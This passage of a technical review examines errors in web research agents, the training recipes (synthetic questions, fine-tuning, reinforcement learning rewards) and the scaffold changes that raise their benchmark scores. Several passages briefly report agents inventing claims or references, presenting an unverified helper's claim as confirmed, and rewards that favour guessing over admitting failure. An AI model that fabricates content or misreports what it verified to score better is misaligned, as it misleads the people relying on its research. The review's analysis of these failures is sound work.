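The taxonomy of 555 errors depends least on AI judgement, because people identified the errors and built the categories. But the annotators did not always agree. On average, 63% of the errors one annotator identified overlapped with the other's, and the final list included errors that only one of them had found.

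The experts who made the final judgments in the span study could see the correct answer while they worked. Knowing that a run had failed may have made them more likely to find an error in it. This could have inflated one of the study's strongest results, that 97.3% of failed runs contained at least one error.

For long reports, Zhang and colleagues compared labels from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with labels from human experts on the output of two agents. Agreement was fairly high, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they measured it only for the three broad groups of reasoning, retrieval and writing, so the exact share of a single failure mode, such as the 18.95% for invented content, is less certain.

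The hallucination study relies most heavily on AI judges. Its claim checker was right on 95.2% of a standard set of claims about Wikipedia articles and 87.3% of scientific claims. Two people also reviewed 20 research trajectories, containing about 8,800 claims and actions. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed. The researchers revised the system's instructions after each round, and by the third the share fell to about 4%. Because the same reviews guided the revisions, the final figure may be too favourable.

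Zhan and colleagues also asked an AI model to name the root cause of each failure, meaning the earliest error that made the run fail, on the 50 queries that called for a short answer or a statement that no answer existed. For most agents, the usual root cause was an invented claim in a summary the agent wrote partway through its research. This result deserves more caution than the error rates, because AI models are poor at finding where a run first went wrong.

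Wang and colleagues tested how well models find the first error in a run, using 1,000 trajectories with verified errors. Four models that read the whole run identified the first error 10% to 16% of the time. The best result with a method designed for the task was 24%. In the snooker run, most of the simpler methods noticed that the agent had confused the winner with the loser, but missed its earlier mistake of choosing the match too soon. The root-cause judge had an easier task because it received a timeline with suspected errors already marked, but errors missing from the timeline could still mislead it.

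The types of error also vary with the agent and the questions. In the span study, GPT-5's first errors mostly involved evidence and Gemini's mostly involved conditions, while Claude's were more evenly divided. OAgent produced relatively more evidence errors than MiroFlow with the same models. GAIA questions led to more mistakes in processing information that the agent had already found. A ranking based on one agent and one set of tasks, like that of Wan and colleagues, might therefore change with another agent.

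An agent's scaffold sometimes matters more than its model. Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and ran it on 20 queries. The share of spreading errors that appeared late in the run barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the agent relied on early search results about as much as before. This test of one agent is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that a better model doesn't automatically correct a weakness in how the agent works.

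Demanding tasks can also encourage particular failures. One report assignment in Zhang and colleagues' test required at least 6,000 words and 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. An agent that finds only ten suitable papers for that report has more reason to invent references than an agent asked to name one television series. The percentages for long reports are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent invents things on a test like BrowseComp.

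### Frequent errors and fatal errors

Many errors don't prevent a correct answer. In the span study, 36.9% of successful runs contained at least one error. Combined with the other totals, this implies that about half of all runs failed, and that failure was much more common in runs with an error (about 73%) than in runs without one (about 4%).

Wang and colleagues found that evidence gaps were the most common fault in agents' runs. But runs with these gaps failed less often than runs in which the agent skipped a necessary check, searched among the wrong candidates, clung to an early idea or misunderstood a condition.

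A web research agent can present an unsupported claim as confirmed and still give the right answer. In one run, the agent had to identify an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad over two years. A helper agent said the historian was Alexis Peri and reported that she had given all seven talks, although the record contained no searches by the helper and some of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent repeated the claim as if it had confirmed it, and gave the correct essay title.

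Choosing the wrong snooker match was more damaging because the agent based its later work on it. Even if it had found the referee's date, it would still have been adding up the points from the wrong match. To recover, it would have had to abandon that match and look for others.

Zhan and colleagues provide another reason not to judge an agent by its number of errors, which is that an agent can avoid some errors by giving up. Of the six agents they tested, Grok and OpenAI's had the highest rates of invented claims, at about 15% each, but they also correctly answered the most of the 25 solvable short-answer questions, with 24% and 28%. Salesforce's agent had a lower rate, at 11%, but answered none of those questions correctly because it usually reported that there was no answer. There were too few agents and questions to show that inventing claims helps.

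*AgentAtlas* (2026) proposes recording the kind of mistake separately from its impact, which distinguishes a misread page that the agent later corrects from one that leads to a wrong final result. The paper also describes an earlier method, AgentRx, for finding the first step from which a failed run could no longer recover, which a count of all errors doesn't identify.

The difference matters when a developer chooses what to fix. For example, an agent might make two kinds of mistake on a 50-step task. In 5% of steps it accepts a claim without enough evidence, but nine times out of ten this does no harm, because the claim is true or the agent checks it later. In another 1% of steps it commits to a wrong candidate and never recovers.

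Each step has a 0.5% chance of ruining the task through an unsupported claim and a 1% chance of ruining it through a wrong candidate. Compounded over 50 steps, these rates give the agent a 47% chance (0.985^50) of completing the task. The table shows the effect of different fixes.

| Change | Steps with an error | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 47% |
| Halve the unsupported claims | 3.5% | 53% |
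| Remove all the unsupported claims | 1% | 61% |
| Remove the wrong candidates | 5% | 78% |

Removing the rare fault raises task success by 31 points. Halving the common fault raises it by only six, although this prevents two and a half times as many errors. Even removing the common fault entirely raises task success by less than 31 points.

These numbers are invented, and others could reverse the result. If fewer than 60% of the unsupported claims were harmless, halving them would help more than removing the wrong candidates. The benefit of fixing a fault depends on how often it occurs multiplied by how often it ruins the task. The span study doesn't establish how often any fault ruins the task, because it only compares how often runs with different faults failed. Many runs contained several faults, and a difficult question may cause an agent both to stick with a bad candidate and to fail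 for other reasons. An agent with one fault fixed might still fail in another way, which would make the real gain smaller than in the example.

In the example, removing the wrong candidates raises the share of error-free steps only from 94% to 95%. A developer who watched only that figure would have little reason to expect the agent's task completion rate to rise from 47% to 78%.

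## How does further training fix these failures, and how much does each change add?

Developers who know which mistakes ruin an agent's answers can rewrite the scaffold or train the model further to make fewer of them. Most published training methods follow the same recipe. Developers write hard questions with known answers, collect successful attempts at them, fine-tune the model on those attempts, and then train it with reinforcement learning. Many also run ablations, in which they remove or replace one part of the recipe and measure how the score changes.

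### The recipe, step by step

In *WebSailor-V2*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a web research agent from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open Alibaba model. They first needed questions that an agent couldn't answer with one or two searches, so they started with one person, place or thing, used web tools to find others connected to it, and recorded the connections as a graph. Earlier developers had usually extended a simple question one link at a time, which mostly produces chains and trees. Li and colleagues also linked existing points to each other, creating loops, so an agent would have to combine several findings to reach one answer.

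They then picked small parts of the graph and had a language model write questions about them. The questions described people and dates vaguely instead of naming them. Some contained plausible but false details that the agent would have to check, such as the publication year of another paper by the same author. The answers were already in the graph, so nobody had to research them. The finished set had more than 30,000 questions.

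Such questions should discourage shallow search, because an agent that accepts the first plausible page will usually be wrong. The evidence for this is indirect. Li and colleagues' agent beat agents trained on simpler questions, but those agents also started from different models. The team also trained a model on BrowseComp's own questions, which should have given it an unfair advantage on that test, but the results were much worse than with the synthetic questions. They suspect that BrowseComp is too small and too inconsistent to learn from.

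In the second step, strong existing models attempt the questions, and the developers keep the good trajectories. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) kept those with a correct answer, valid tool calls and enough supporting evidence. *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) also used trajectories with some bad steps, but did not train the model to imitate those steps. Each mistake stayed in the model's input, and the model learned from the recovery that followed.

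The third step is supervised fine-tuning on the selected trajectories. The model learns to reproduce the thoughts and actions in them but not the search results, which come from the web.

Reinforcement learning comes last, and live search makes it difficult. Searches cost money, providers limit queries, and pages sometimes fail to load, which can make a good decision look like a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore built a simulated web from an offline copy of Wikipedia and used it to find settings that worked. They did the final training on the real web, with software that stored earlier results, retried failed requests and switched to backup sources.

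Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's score from 24.4% to 35.3% on BrowseComp, from 28.3% to 44.1% on its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, from 61.7% to 73.7% on XBench, and from 66.0% to 74.1% on a text-only part of GAIA. These comparisons start from the fine-tuned model, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning added.

Li and colleagues also measured how often at least one of three attempts was right. On XBench this rate rose by only 3 points, while the success rate of a single attempt rose by 12. On GAIA the gains were 2.9 and 8.1 points. The fine-tuned model could evidently already answer most of the questions that the final model answered, but it needed several tries. The improvement is considerable for a person who asks once and doesn't know which of three answers to believe. On BrowseComp the two gains were closer, at 7.5 and 10.9 points, so there the model probably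 also learned to answer questions that it couldn't answer before.

### How reinforcement learning scores an attempt

In most of these projects, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, used eight attempts per question and gave each a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then calculated the group-relative advantage of each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

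advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts at the acne question give the right enrolment figure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely, with three times as much weight on each success as on each failure. The rarer outcome always gets more weight per attempt, so if six of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73.

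Some developers change the formula. Li and colleagues subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the first example.

If all eight attempts at a question fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each question will fail all eight on 85% of questions, compared with 17% for a model that succeeds on 20%. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for fine-tuning first, but the problem can persist afterward. In Dou and colleagues' training, all attempts had the same reward in about 66% of the groups.

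Another weakness of the formula is that it gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent searches the right register, opens the right trial, and then reports the planned enrolment instead of the actual one. Training discourages all three actions, although only the last was wrong. Over many attempts these errors partly cancel out, because good searches occur more often in successful attempts. But the longer the attempt, the harder it is to tell which actions mattered.

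### Rewarding useful steps

Dou and colleagues tried to solve this credit problem and to stop agents from holding on to an early wrong idea. Their agent, FALCA, uses the small open model Qwen3.5-4B in two roles. A Searcher looks for evidence and proposes candidate answers. For each candidate, a Falsifier that doesn't share the Searcher's history looks for evidence against it and reports which conditions it fails. In one XBench run, the Searcher proposed the company Alibaba. The Falsifier found that Alibaba's listing year and its finance chief's background and appointment date didn't fit the question. The Searcher then turned to the data-centre company VNET, checked the remaining conditions and gave the correct answer.

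The training used three kinds of reward. The first was for a correct final answer. The second was for stretches of work that led to an intermediate goal, such as identifying a person the question mentions only indirectly. The third was for individual steps, which a larger language model rated as harmful, neutral, useful or critical. A step could earn a high score by ruling out a candidate, even if the agent later gave the wrong answer.

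Qwen3.5-4B averaged 55.5% on five tests with the Falsifier but no further training, and 64.7% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The gain was largest on BrowseComp, where the score rose from 39.0% to 56.0%. It was only 1.5 points on WideSearch, a test of collecting many separate facts, where a single wrong candidate matters less.

Fine-tuning alone brought the average to 60.5%. Dou and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the final answer brought no measurable benefit, with an average of 60.1%, while using the intermediate rewards raised the average to 64.7%. Another variant, which normalised the advantages within each group as in the formula above, averaged 61.2%.

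A model's judgement of single steps was useful as a reward, even though AI models are poor at finding where a run first went wrong. Training averages over a very large number of steps, so a judge that is right somewhat more often than chance could still improve the agent.

The benefit of the training also depended on the Falsifier. Without it, the trained model averaged 52.8%, only one point more than the untrained model in an ordinary scaffold (51.8%). Dou and colleagues conclude that the Falsifier was the main source of the gains. But adding it to the untrained model had raised the average by less than four points, so it would be as accurate to say that the training and the Falsifier only worked well together.

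### Longer searches and full contexts

An agent may stop early because it has run out of room for more tokens. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) used a search engine so sensitive to wording that a reasonable query could fail because it used the wrong form of a name. Their agent often had to rephrase its queries many times. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with room for 128,000 tokens per run and increased the reward for an answer by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 15% at 30 calls. A completely wrong answer earned no bonus, so the agent couldn't gain anything by searching aimlessly.

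The software also limited what the agent had to reread. It kept all of the agent's reasoning and a list of its actions, but only the five most recent tool results, and replaced older results with a short marker.

Training raised the model's XBench score from 51.1% to 59.8%. When Nong and colleagues repeated the training with a limit of only 64,000 tokens, the model scored 22.8%, far below the untrained model. Many runs had hit the limit before reaching an answer. The agent's runs then became short and incomplete, and its rewards fell almost to zero. Only 67% of the final model's runs ended in a valid answer.

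Keeping only recent search results in the agent's context also helped. When the agent kept every result, training hardly raised its reward, and it scored 49.6% on XBench. With only recent results, it averaged 55 tool calls per question instead of 30, yet its final context was less than half as long. Removing older results can also remove evidence the agent needs. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which the software had removed a result containing evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had already recorded the evidence in its reasoning. The other 11 runs, in which the evidence was lost, all had more than 40 tool calls.

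Ma and colleagues' agent, Traverse, decides when to clear its context. It does this with a tool that replaces its search history with a summary of evidence and failed ideas. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on trajectories in which a stronger model used this tool, then applied reinforcement learning.

The first attempts at reinforcement learning made the agent worse. On 185 BrowseComp questions, the fine-tuned model scored 60.4% before reinforcement learning and 51.7% after training that gave every part of a run the same advantage. During that training, the agent cleared its context later and later, then almost stopped clearing it, and more of its runs overflowed the context window.

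Ma and colleagues identify two causes. One is the credit problem. An agent may search badly for a long time, clear its context, and then find the answer, and training will reward the bad searching too. The other is that each clearing splits an attempt into separate training samples. If one of eight attempts is split into five parts and the others are undivided, that attempt supplies five of the twelve samples and has far more influence than any other. Correcting only this uneven weighting raised the score to 57.8%, still below that of the fine-tuned model.

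Training only on the last part of each run, after the agent's final clearing of its context, solved this problem and raised the score to 65.2%. The last part is closest to the outcome, so the reward is more informative about it. The agent still learns when to clear its context, because a run that overflows the context ends at that point and counts as a failure.

An agent can also fail to use evidence that is already in its context. To address this, Wang and colleagues, who used eight attempts per question, turned their agent's runs into reading-comprehension tasks. They replaced the short search extracts in each run with the full web pages, producing texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. They then trained the model to answer the original question from the text without any tools. For failed runs, they added evidence from a successful run so that the text always contained the answer. After this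 training, they returned to ordinary reinforcement learning with search.

A version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned for research scored 31.4% on 300 BrowseComp questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 34.6%, while training of the same total length with reading exercises in the middle raised it to 36.8%. The agent trained with the exercises opened almost twice as many pages per question as the one trained without them, and repeated fewer of its searches. The average score across three research tests was 41.5% with the exercises in the middle but 38.9% when they came last, probably because the model lost some of its skill at using the tools.

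### Ending with an answer

An agent may research a question well but then give its answer in the wrong format or give no answer at all. Training can also cause this failure. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Search-R1, a simple agent trained with reinforcement learning to search Wikipedia. They first rewarded it using the F1 score, which gives partial credit when some words of the answer match the reference. During training, the agent's overall accuracy repeatedly dropped because it answered fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. A missing answer earned zero, the same as a wrong one, so the reward did not discourage the agent from leaving questions unanswered.

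Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent gave no answer and another 0.1 if it never searched. This stopped the collapse and raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 39.1% to 42.9%. If a wrong answer earns zero, however, an agent that has found nothing does better to guess than to give no answer and lose 0.1. Guessing doesn't lower accuracy, which counts only correct answers, but a person who relies on the agent might prefer it to admit failure.

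Li and colleagues gave negative rewards for format errors and invalid tool calls, but ignored attempts that ran out of room before answering, since they might have been going well. When they trained on every failed attempt, the model eventually stopped following the required format. Wang and colleagues counted attempts that ran out of room as failures. No direct comparison shows which choice is better.

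Much of the gain from training may come from the model finishing more of its runs rather than doing better research. Before training, 87.6% of the runs of Nong and colleagues' model ended in a valid answer, and afterwards 99.9% did. If the model had learned only to finish, and its additional answers were right as often as the others, its score would have risen from 51.1% to about 58% on XBench and from 36.4% to about 42% on BrowseComp-ZH. The scores it actually reached were 59.8% and 38.5%. These estimates are probably too high, because the unfinished runs are likely to have involved harder questions. The share of valid answers may also have differed between the tests.

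### Three changes to one agent

Most ablations remove a part from a finished agent, which makes it hard to see how the parts combine. Xu and colleagues varied three parts of Search-R1's training separately, then combined the best choices. They kept the training questions and search tool the same, and tested models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family.

The first change was to the prompt. The original required the agent to reason in writing every time it received new information. During training, the agent began to produce more and more empty reasoning sections, until its performance collapsed. A prompt with instructions only to search and give an answer raised the larger model's average from 40.3% to 42.2%.

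The second change was to the reward. With the new prompt, a reward for exactly matching the reference answer gave 42.2%, and F1 with the two penalties gave 42.9%.

Xu and colleagues also compared three methods of updating the model. PPO, the original choice, trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group-relative advantage. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest of the three, uses each attempt's own reward directly. PPO gave 42.2%, GRPO 43.3% and REINFORCE 43.7%. GRPO's training often collapsed, which the researchers attribute to large differences between attempts in the same group.

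On the larger model, the three changes added 1.9, 0.7 and 1.5 points when applied separately, a total of 4.1. Together they added 3.9 points and brought the model to 44.2%, so the gains almost fully added up. On the smaller model, the separate gains were 0.8, 2.4 and 3.1 points, or 6.3 in total, but the combination added only 4.2, so the gains overlapped. Perhaps the new reward and the new update method prevented some of the same failures.

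All three changes refined an agent that already worked. Without any of this training, the larger model scored 17.2% in the same search setup, so the original reinforcement learning had added 23 points, about six times as much as the refinements. Part of that gain may come from learning to phrase answers as the test expects, because Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

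These findings may not carry over to longer research. Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question on average, which gives errors little opportunity to compound. The agents from Dou's and Nong's teams made more than 50 tool calls. Li and colleagues trained with a version of GRPO on much longer tasks and report steady improvement. After trying many methods, they think the data and a stable search environment matter more than the algorithm.

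### Do the gains add up to a jump?

The table lists the main results. The first seven rows show the effect of a whole training stage, and the others show the effect of one choice within a stage.

| Change | Study and base model | Test | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no fine-tuning first | Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven question sets | 17.2 → 40.3 | 23.1 |
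| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Dou and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp | 39.0 → 56.0 | 17.0 |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp | 24.4 → 35.3 | 10.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no fine-tuning first | Nong and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | XBench | 51.1 → 59.8 | 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 185 BrowseComp questions | 60.4 → 65.2 | 4.8 |
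| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Dou and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | Average of five tests | 60.5 → 64.7 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 300 BrowseComp questions | 31.4 → 34.6 | 3.2 |
| Room for 128,000 tokens instead of 64,000 | Nong and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | XBench | 22.8 → 59.8 | 37.0 |
| Training on the last part of a run instead of all parts | Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 185 BrowseComp questions | 51.7 → 65.2 | 13.5 |
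| Keeping only recent tool results | Nong and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | XBench | 49.6 → 59.8 | 10.2 |
| Rewards for intermediate steps | Dou and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | Average of five tests | 60.1 → 64.7 | 4.6 |
| Penalties for not searching or answering | Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven question sets | 39.1 → 42.9 | 3.8 |
| Reading exercises | Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 300 BrowseComp questions | 34.6 → 36.8 | 2.2 |
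| Simpler prompt during training | Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven question sets | 40.3 → 42.2 | 1.9 |
| REINFORCE instead of PPO | Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven question sets | 42.2 → 43.7 | 1.5 |

The two largest gains from a single choice come from comparisons with training runs that broke down. The agent trained with more room scored 37 points higher than the one trained with less, largely because training with less room ruined the agent. The gain over the untrained model was 8.7 points. The other choices added between 1.5 and about 10 points.

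If one wrong setting makes every training run collapse, a developer who corrects it may get the whole benefit of the training at once. To outsiders, a minor change would seem to have produced a large gain.

When training already works, further changes typically bring modest gains that partly add up. Because errors compound, these gains in task success require very little improvement per step. If an average BrowseComp question took 50 steps and the p^n formula held, an increase from 24.4% to 35.3% would mean that step accuracy had risen from 97.2% to 97.9%, or that about a quarter fewer steps failed.

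Suppose a developer finds three fixes, each of which cuts the remaining failure rate per step by a quarter. Task success would rise from 24% to 35%, then 45%, then 55%. If all three arrived in one release, users would see an agent that used to fail about three times out of four succeed more than half the time. The published ablations make this plausible, although the overlap in Xu and colleagues' smaller model suggests that real fixes often add less when combined.

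The difference is larger when a developer switches to a newer base model. Li and colleagues' agent reached 35.3% on BrowseComp after the full recipe. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a later Alibaba model of similar size, scores 61.0% before they train it. Even Qwen3.5-4B, with about an eighth as many parameters as Li and colleagues' model, scores 32.7% in Dou and colleagues' comparison. The scaffolds differed, and newer models may remember more of the answers. But Alibaba had presumably also done much of this kind of training on the newer models before releasing them. A team that builds on such a model gets all of those gains at once and doesn't see the separate changes that produced them.

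### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested each model three times and report scores of 34.6% ± 2.4 without the reading exercises and 36.8% ± 3.8 with them, ranges that overlap widely. The exercises raised the average on all three research tests for both models they tried, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Testing one trained model repeatedly also doesn't show how much the result depends on luck in training. Measuring that would require repeating the whole training several times, which is expensive. Ma and colleagues, for example, used 96 graphics processors for their reinforcement learning.

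Small tests add to the uncertainty. With 185 questions and a score near 60%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 3.6 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this error, but a 4.8-point gain from reinforcement learning is still less certain than the 8.7-point loss when Ma and colleagues trained on all parts of each run.

The teams also use the same few tests to guide their work. Li and colleagues, for example, tracked their agent's BrowseComp score during training. A team that tries many settings and keeps those that score best on BrowseComp will partly select for luck and for quirks of that test. But some gains also appear on other kinds of tests. Ma and colleagues' agent, with its new scaffold and training, scored 58.1% on a set of financial research questions, compared with 38.4% for its base model.

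Scores from different papers are hardly comparable. Ma and colleagues' table lists a BrowseComp-ZH score of 72.3% for MiroThinker-1.7-mini, an open research agent from the company MiroMind. When Nong and colleagues tested the same agent with their own search tools, it scored 32.0%, and only 60% of its runs ended in a valid answer. This 40-point difference is larger than any gain from training in the table above. Dou and colleagues list a BrowseComp score of 43.4% for Tongyi DeepResearch, another Alibaba agent with 30 billion parameters. That is eight points above Li and colleagues' result, but for the same reason, we can't tell from the two scores alone whether training caused the difference or which change in training did.

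The agents that most people use are the least understood, because their developers haven't published comparable ablations. Li and colleagues list OpenAI's Deep Research at 51.5% on BrowseComp, and Ma and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. The developers may use the same recipe as the open projects with more computing and better questions, or methods that no open project has tried. The open experiments can't show whether a single change produced the improvement in any of these developers' releases.

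## How much can improve without any further training?

When a company releases a new version of a research agent, it usually changes both the model and the scaffold, which is the software around the model. The new version may have a better search tool, a higher step limit or a second agent that checks the first one's answers. If its score jumps, people tend to credit the training, although the scaffold may have produced much of the gain. To measure the scaffold's share, researchers keep the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed and change only the scaffold.

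### Clearing a full context

DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4% when the company tested it on BrowseComp with a context window of 128,000 tokens, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). At least about a fifth of the questions needed a larger window.

DeepSeek then had the scaffold shorten the history whenever a run had filled 80% of the context window. In one version, a summary replaced the history and the agent continued from there. The average run grew to 364 steps, and the score reached 60.2%. In another version, the scaffold deleted all earlier tool calls and the agent continued. This cruder method raised the score to 67.6%, 16 points above the original, with the same weights.

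Deleting may work better than summarising because a summary can preserve a mistake, such as a wrong candidate the agent has accepted. This explanation would fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in models that saw their own earlier errors, but DeepSeek's scores don't establish it.

The gain is surprisingly large for the number of runs that overflowed. If 20% of the questions overflowed and all of those runs failed, the model would have solved about 64% of the rest. To gain 16 points from the overflowing questions alone, it would have had to solve 81% of them, even though they were probably harder. Either overflow was much more common than 20%, or clearing the context also corrected runs that would have fitted in the window but ended in a wrong answer.

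Other models benefit less. Steel.dev, a website that collects developers' published scores, lists the open model Kimi K3 at 90.4% with its full million-token window and 91.2% when the scaffold compresses the context at 300,000 tokens. The choice of method matters more for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which scores 69.0% with a simple method of folding old context and 78.6% when the scaffold deletes it all.

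### More searches and better search tools

An agent's BrowseComp score also depends on how many searches it may make. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one service, has measured this with the models held fixed. The table gives some of the vendor's own results from August 2026, published in OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, for agents using Perplexity's search engine.

| Model | 1 search turn | 5 search turns | 25 search turns |
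|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% |

Going from one turn to 25 raised Opus 5's score by 53 points and its cost per question from $0.14 to $0.99. At the lowest budget, some runs failed because the agent gave no answer. In one run that OpenRouter published, the agent used its only turn on two broad searches, found many candidates and stopped without naming any.

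The search engine also affected scores. With 25 turns, Opus 5 scored 89.0% with Perplexity, 86.3% with Parallel and 82.2% with Exa. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 74.0% with Perplexity, 56.0% with Parallel and 68.4% with Exa, so Parallel was the second-best engine for Opus 5 but the worst for Luna.

The smaller differences are uncertain because OpenRouter used different numbers of questions for different configurations, from about 100 to 1,241 at the largest budget. The 95% range for Opus 5's best score is 86.2% to 91.3%. The agents also saw only short extracts from the search results and couldn't open pages, so they should score lower than a full research agent would. Neither limitation could explain a gain of 53 points.

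A higher token limit only helps a model that can use the extra tokens. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report published with the model), Anthropic describes raising the limit on BrowseComp from one million to ten million tokens per question, with the scaffold summarising the context along the way. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 improved, mainly because they solved more of the very hard questions, but the older Sonnet 4.5 didn't improve.

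### Checking the draft answer

A scaffold can also check a draft answer before the user sees it. Wan and colleagues built such a checker, DeepVerifier, from their taxonomy of research errors. It first summarises which sources the agent visited and what it found there. It then compares the summary with the taxonomy and writes up to three questions about the draft's weakest points, such as whether a certain source states a certain figure. A second agent searches for the answers, and a judge then scores the draft from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the original agent gets written feedback and tries again.

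Without the narrow questions, the checker tended to solve the whole task again and make the same mistakes as the agent. Wan and colleagues tested three versions of the checker on answers to GAIA questions that require web browsing. Their published rates correspond to these counts for 90 answers, 42 wrong and 48 right.

| Checker | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 30 | 10 |
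| Without narrow questions | 20 | 3 |
| Without its own searches | 6 | 0 |

Checking helps only if the agent's retries correct more answers than they spoil. Suppose the retries correct a third of the 30 wrong answers that the full version caught and spoil a fifth of the ten right answers it rejected. The agent gains ten right answers and loses two, which raises its score from 48 out of 90 (53%) to 56 (62%). With the version that can't search, the same rate of correction would gain only two answers.

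A second round would add much less. Of the 40 rejected answers, 18 are now right and 22 are wrong. At the same rates, the checker catches about 16 of the wrong answers and rejects about four of the right ones. But the questions the agent still gets wrong are the harder ones. If it corrects only one of those answers and changes one right answer to a wrong one, the total number of right answers stays the same.

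Wan and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. Early rounds corrected many answers, but corrections soon became rare, while the checker kept rejecting some right answers in every round. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on the full GAIA set rose from about 52% to 60.1% after four rounds, then fell to about 59% after ten. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10% after two rounds and ended at 9%. On XBench, it rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds, fell back to 41% after three, and ended at 44%. The peak scores slightly overstate the method's benefit, because a user wouldn't know in advance which round to stop at. The checker also does its own research and may suggest an answer, so part of the gain may come from the additional searching.

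If a retry had the same chance of success on every question, checking would help whenever the checker rejected a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. If the agent's accuracy is a, and the checker rejects a share c of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, one round of checking and retrying would change accuracy by a(1 − a)(c − r). Real agents tend to fail again on questions they have already failed, so c must exceed r by a wider margin for checking to help.

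A check that improved one agent could make a better agent slightly worse. If an agent starts with 81 of 90 answers right, the same checker catches about six of its nine wrong answers but rejects about 17 of its right ones. With the retry rates from the first round of the example, the agent gains about two right answers and loses about three. At those rates, checking stops helping once the agent is right about 85% of the time.

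### Several attempts and several agents

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to run the agent several times and choose one of the answers. DeepSeek tried this on BrowseComp, taking the answer from the run with the fewest steps. This was about as accurate as deleting the context but took far more steps in total.

Choosing among several attempts can't raise the score above the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on Toolathlon, a test of 108 tasks in office work, online shops, data analysis and web research. A single attempt succeeded 80.6% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 87.0% of the tasks. A perfect way of choosing among the three attempts would therefore have added only 6.4 points.

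Multiple attempts may solve more tasks between them if they use different scaffolds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, failing seven with each. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so it failed only one task with both. Some of this difference is chance, since two runs with the same scaffold would also differ.

In a multi-agent system, the agents divide the work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an orchestrator that can only give assignments to subagents, which do the searching. Each subagent has its own tools and its own context window of 200,000 tokens, so a long search by one doesn't take up space in the others' context windows. The table compares BrowseComp scores for single agents and multi-agent systems that use the same model. The scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are from Anthropic's system cards, as reported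 by R&D World (2026). The multi-agent score for Opus 4.6 is directly from its system card, and the other scores are from Steel.dev.

| Model | Single agent | Multi-agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 1.9 |
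| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 |

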